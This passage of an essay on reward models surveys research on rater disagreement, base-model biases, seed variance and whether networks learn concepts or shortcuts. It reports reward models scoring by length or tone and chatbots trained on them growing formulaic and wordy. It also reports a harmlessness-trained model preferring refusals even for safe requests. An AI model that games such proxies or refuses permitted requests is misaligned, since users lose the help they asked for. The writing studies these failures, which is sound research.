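| Full guide | 4 | 2 | 6 | −6 | 1.09 |
| Shorter guide | 3 | 2 | 5 | −4 | 0.81 |
| Rough notes | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0.54 |
| Clear paragraph (new) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.27 |

The two groups rank the three labelled answers in opposite orders, so raters split 60-40 on every pair. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly, 0.27 apart. The answers are also evenly spaced in detail, so the model gives detail a weight of 0.27 and clarity a weight of zero. Any weight on clarity would raise both guides' scores relative to the notes and make the spacing uneven.

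All hundred raters would prefer the clear paragraph to the rough notes, but the model scores the paragraph lower because it has less detail. Nothing in the labels supported a higher score, because the raters' disagreement about detail hid their shared preference for clarity.

Labelling the paragraph would fix this example, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that labelling isn't always enough. Their proof starts with three responses arranged like the ones above and adds a near-copy of each, including one that every rater slightly prefers to the original. This copy and its original have almost the same features, so moderate weights give them similar scores, and ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss. The larger differences that raters dispute therefore determine the weights, and those weights rank the copy below the original.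 A model that could give each response any score would never do this, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues also prove that taking a majority vote first doesn't help, because any rule for a linear model that uses only majority verdicts must sometimes rank a pair against every rater's preference.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare the situation to spending a limited budget. If all raters agreed and some set of weights fitted their labels, training could keep scaling those weights up until every pair was right. Disagreement prevents this, because a large gap on a disputed pair is a confident prediction that many raters will contradict. The weights therefore stay small, and training gives the most weight to the differences that reduce the loss most, which are large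 or common in the data, so a small difference that everyone cares about can be outweighed.

### Would a bigger network or better data help?

Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a network with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width.

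These results show only that each kind of model fails on some dataset. For polynomials, the dataset used in the proof grows with the degree, from 8 responses for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10, so a developer with a fixed dataset and a very large network may never encounter the problem. The theorems also don't show how often it occurs. Halpern and colleagues point out that the linear model is a special case, in which developers freeze the language model's features and train only the final layer. Developers often train the features too.

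Unanimity among many raters is rare, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when developers replace raters with a few written principles. A response could then score higher than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. They also find that, under suitable assumptions, a linear model ranks unanimous pairs correctly if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the differences are all the same size, though it can still overrule majorities. In the example above, even coverage would mean showing raters responses that differ only in clarity. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the training method and reports fewer violations than standard training on both synthetic and real data.

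### The same labels on different base models

The example assumed that the reward model had features for detail and clarity. In practice, its features come from the base model, the language model that developers turn into a reward model.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined what reward models favour where raters have given little guidance. They used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (Tokens are the words and word fragments a language model processes, and these models have between 128,000 and 256,000 of them.) One developer had built reward models on both Gemma, a language model from Google, and Llama, from Meta. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variations on "love", while the Llama version scored "freedom" highest.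 The lowest-scoring answers differed too, with slurs and words for violence at the bottom of one list and mostly scraps of computer code at the bottom of the other.

Most of the ten models gave higher scores to more frequent words, whether the question asked for the best thing ever or the worst. Raters have no obvious reason to want that, but a language model learns how common words are when it is trained to predict text, so the pattern may come from pretraining. Both of the developer's models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference data are responsible, since such words appear disproportionately in responses that raters rejected. If so, the models learned these low scores from the labels, even though no rater intended them.

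The ten models differed in size and training as well as in their base, so this comparison can't show that the base model caused the differences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by building reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and training settings. They then compared the models' scores for two groups of words used in psychology, "agency" words about individual achievement, such as "success", and "communion" words about relationships, such as "friends". The Llama model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma model did, and communion words lower. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing.

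Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models. The formula for ideal reinforcement learning implies that, for any two language models, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities acts as a score that would turn one into the other. They calculated a version of this score that gives less weight to very unlikely words. On the score that would turn Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. Both models had already been trained further as chatbots, which can involve preference labels, but the same split between agency and communion words appeared in the versions that had only learned to predict text.

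Training on more labels narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, which had mostly faded by about 100,000 pairs from a larger dataset. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Two reward models from another team showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's behaviour.

This is strong evidence that the base model affects scores where the labels don't fully determine them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary responses, because raters almost never compare one-word answers to such questions. The difference is also one of emphasis. Among the ten public models, even those built on Llama had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, on average, and all ten models' rankings of the tokens were positively correlated. The base model seems to affect how a reward model weighs one good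 thing against another, which is also what the sixty and the forty disagree about.

### The same labels and a different random seed

Reward models can differ even when they share a design and all their training data. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the sample of text it learns from. They then trained five reward models from each, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 for each task and model size.

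On new pairs like those in the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones matched raters' choices on helpfulness 69.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when the researchers had the models pick the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds chose differently more than half the time. Reinforcement learning then moved the chatbot towards responses on which the reward models disagreed more.

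Reward models with other pretraining seeds gave the response a model scored highest out of 16 a markedly lower score than the model itself did. Models with the same pretraining seed scored it higher than models with other seeds did. Choosing a different response may not matter much if several are about equally good, but these gaps show that part of the top response's high score came from the random seed used in pretraining. The labels were consistent with many ways of scoring new responses, and a standard accuracy test didn't reveal which one a developer had.

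*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for ten reward models trained on the same data. The variance of their scores for a single response averaged more than 4. That figure is harder to interpret than the disagreement about the best of 16, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores could increase the variance without changing any ranking.

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces errors that only some of them make. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this helped, especially when the models had different pretraining seeds, but that some errors remained because every model made them. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained to summarize became too wordy. Similar scores from several reward models are therefore poor evidence that they measure the right concept, since the scores can also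 be similar because every model rewards length.

### What raises and lowers a score

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined a small public reward model before and after it was trained on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. GPT-4 Turbo marked each conversation for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and sexual content. A regression then estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score with the others held constant.

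Before this training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So the labels moved the model towards something like what the developers wanted and away from style, although style still affected the score. However, a regression can only separate the features included in it, so the estimate for "harmless" also includes the effect of any omitted feature that usually goes with harmlessness.

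The trained reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. They infer that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'.

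That would be encouraging if true, because Anthropic-HH contains plain mistakes, such as the board-game reply, and developers hope the network will ignore them. But the 34% includes pairs where GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the responses, so many of these pairs may just be unclear. The two models could also share a bias. When the researchers rewrote conversations in a more positive tone, the reward model often disagreed with the raters more, as you'd expect if it responds partly to tone.

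*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows a more extreme version of this, in which small changes of wording that keep the meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. The researchers searched for such wordings, so the result doesn't show how often reversals happen by chance. But reinforcement learning is also a search for responses that score well, and it could find the same weaknesses.

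### Harm or refusal?

Looking inside a network can help show whether it has learned a concept or a shortcut. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, by Tanwar and Atanasova, does this for 54 small reward models, which they trained on the helpful labels in Anthropic-HH, the harmless labels, or both. They found the neurons most active on each kind of data and switched them off. Switching off the "harmlessness" neurons in the harmlessness-trained model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 percentage points and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tests. Switching off the "helpfulness" neurons in the helpfulness-trained model lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness by about 5.

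These neurons clearly affect the scores, but that doesn't show they represent harm. One of the tests contains unsafe requests, which a chatbot should refuse, and safe requests that sound dangerous, which it should answer.

| Labels used for training | Unsafe requests: refusal scored higher | Safe requests: answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpful | 11.5% | 91.4% |
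| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The harmlessness-trained model nearly always preferred the refusal, whether or not the request was unsafe. When the researchers switched off its "harmlessness" neurons, its accuracy fell by 27 points on the unsafe requests and rose by 27 points on the safe ones. The neurons seem to have mostly favoured refusals, since accuracy should have fallen on both kinds of request if they had been detecting harm.

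The model trained on both sets of labels was much better at telling the two kinds of request apart. This gives some support to the hopeful reading. Always refusing and always answering each fit only part of its data, and ruling out these shortcuts seems to have led the network to learn something closer to the real distinction.

The same tables suggest another explanation for the harmlessness-trained models' success on adversarial tests of helpfulness, which Tanwar and Atanasova credit to greater robustness. On some ordinary helpfulness tests, these models were right less than 20% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%, so they must have been favouring something that usually goes with worse answers, perhaps brevity or plainness. The adversarial tests penalise responses that only look helpful, so a model that gives low scores to impressive-looking responses would do well on them without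 detecting what is wrong with them.

Tanwar and Atanasova also found that about half of the combined set of "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" neurons belonged to both groups, compared with 30% for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in the model trained on both sets of labels lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, while switching off the others lowered it by about a point or less. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each of the single-purpose models into this model. On harmlessness tests, activity from one tended to raise accuracy and activity from the other to lower it. On helpfulness tests, the effect was close to zero. This is some evidence that the two standards compete for the same parts of a small network, but it comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tests. A network that uses the same neurons for two standards may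 represent both poorly, even if each would have been easy to learn alone.

### The hope that networks find natural categories

The researcher John Wentworth has given the clearest argument that networks might find the right concept despite bad labels. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as he states it in a set of slides, is that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and that many kinds of mind and machine will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

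The 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* uses trees as its example. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference to anything a mile away, but knowing that it is a tree lets you predict a good deal about other trees. A system that has to predict a lot with limited memory therefore benefits from having a concept of trees. Neural networks often do represent trees in a simple way, sometimes with a single neuron, without being explicitly trained to. If David Lewis was right that words tend to refer to natural properties, this would explain how a network could learn to represent the same properties that words refer to.

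Wentworth then applies the idea to labels. Suppose a network has already formed a simple concept of human values by learning to predict text, and developers then train it on labels that match those values only roughly. The easiest way to fit the labels may be to use the concept it already has, in which case the network ends up closer to human values than the labels were. But this only works if the labels are good enough to point to the concept and too noisy for the network to learn how raters produce them. Wentworth warns that there may be no labels that meet both conditions. He put the chance that networks form a simple concept of human values at about 70%, and the chance that they would then learn to use it in training at 10% to 20%.

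Disagreement between raters could help or hurt here. Random slips are the sort of noise that Wentworth's story depends on, since a network can't learn to predict them. But the split between the sixty and the forty recurs from prompt to prompt, and a network trained on a great deal of human writing probably has a concept of what people who like thorough answers would choose. If the majority is wrong, that concept fits the labels better than "what really helps" does. More labels would make the difference easier to detect, so they could pull the network away from the better concept.

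Some independent research supports the idea that networks converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that networks with different designs, training data and tasks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that many high-level concepts correspond roughly to single directions inside a network, which would make them easy for a reward model's final layer to pick out. It adds that real networks seldom separate concepts as perfectly as simple theories predict. Convergence might only reflect that all these networks learn from human text and photographs. That would make it weaker evidence that the categories are natural, though developers who want a model to use "helpful" as people do may not mind.

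The experiments with reward models support the hypothesis for coarse distinctions. Reward models of every kind score "love" and "freedom" far above slurs and fragments of code, and labels can teach them to reward harmlessness. The experiments support the hypothesis much less for judgments that weigh one good thing against another. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed on what "the greatest thing ever" is, though they should have agreed if it were a natural category. The difference between the two families also grew with the size of the language models, at least for "love" and "freedom", whereas one would expect it to shrink if larger networks were converging on such questions.

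Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not settle the debt case. Being informative and being immediately usable both look like natural categories. Even if a network represented both perfectly, the labels would still have to determine how much weight each one gets. Reward models give decisive scores to pairs on which raters disagree, but this doesn't help settle the case, because a network could be decisive whether it had found the right answer or was scoring by length.

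### Telling a concept from its correlates

In most preference data, the good response differs from the bad one in many ways. For example, X is longer and more informative than Y, and probably more formal. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that some such differences are irrelevant to the rater's choice, and that pairs with a single controlled difference would give a clearer signal.

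Researchers could find out which difference a network responds to by changing one thing at a time. They could pad the plan to the length of the explanation, or shorten the explanation without removing any facts. They could also keep the same responses and change the request. *RMGAP* (2026), a test for reward models, does this by pairing four responses in different styles with prompts that each call for one of them. If the user with the debt writes "I'm calling the lender in five minutes", the plan should score higher, and if the user writes "I want to understand how this happened", the explanation should. A reward model that scores responses by length will rate the explanation higher both times.

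A model that passed this test would have learned more than a preference for length, but it might still only be predicting what raters would say. To find out whether a network can do better than its raters, researchers need a case where most raters are wrong and the right answer is known. They could ask people to follow written instructions for a practical task, such as setting up a router, and record who succeeds. Suppose most raters prefer the longer instructions, but people succeed more often with the shorter ones. The researchers would train reward models on the raters' labels, using several unrelated base models, and test them on instructions for new tasks, with length and tone matched. They would then examine the pairs where a model's choice differed from the one raters would have made. If models built on different bases mostly gave higher scores to the instructions that worked, that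 would be good evidence that they had learned a shared concept of helpfulness despite the labels. If models with different bases differed from the raters in different ways, those differences would come from accidents of pretraining. To see whether it matters that the raters' errors follow a pattern, the researchers could repeat the experiment with the same number of wrong labels scattered at random.
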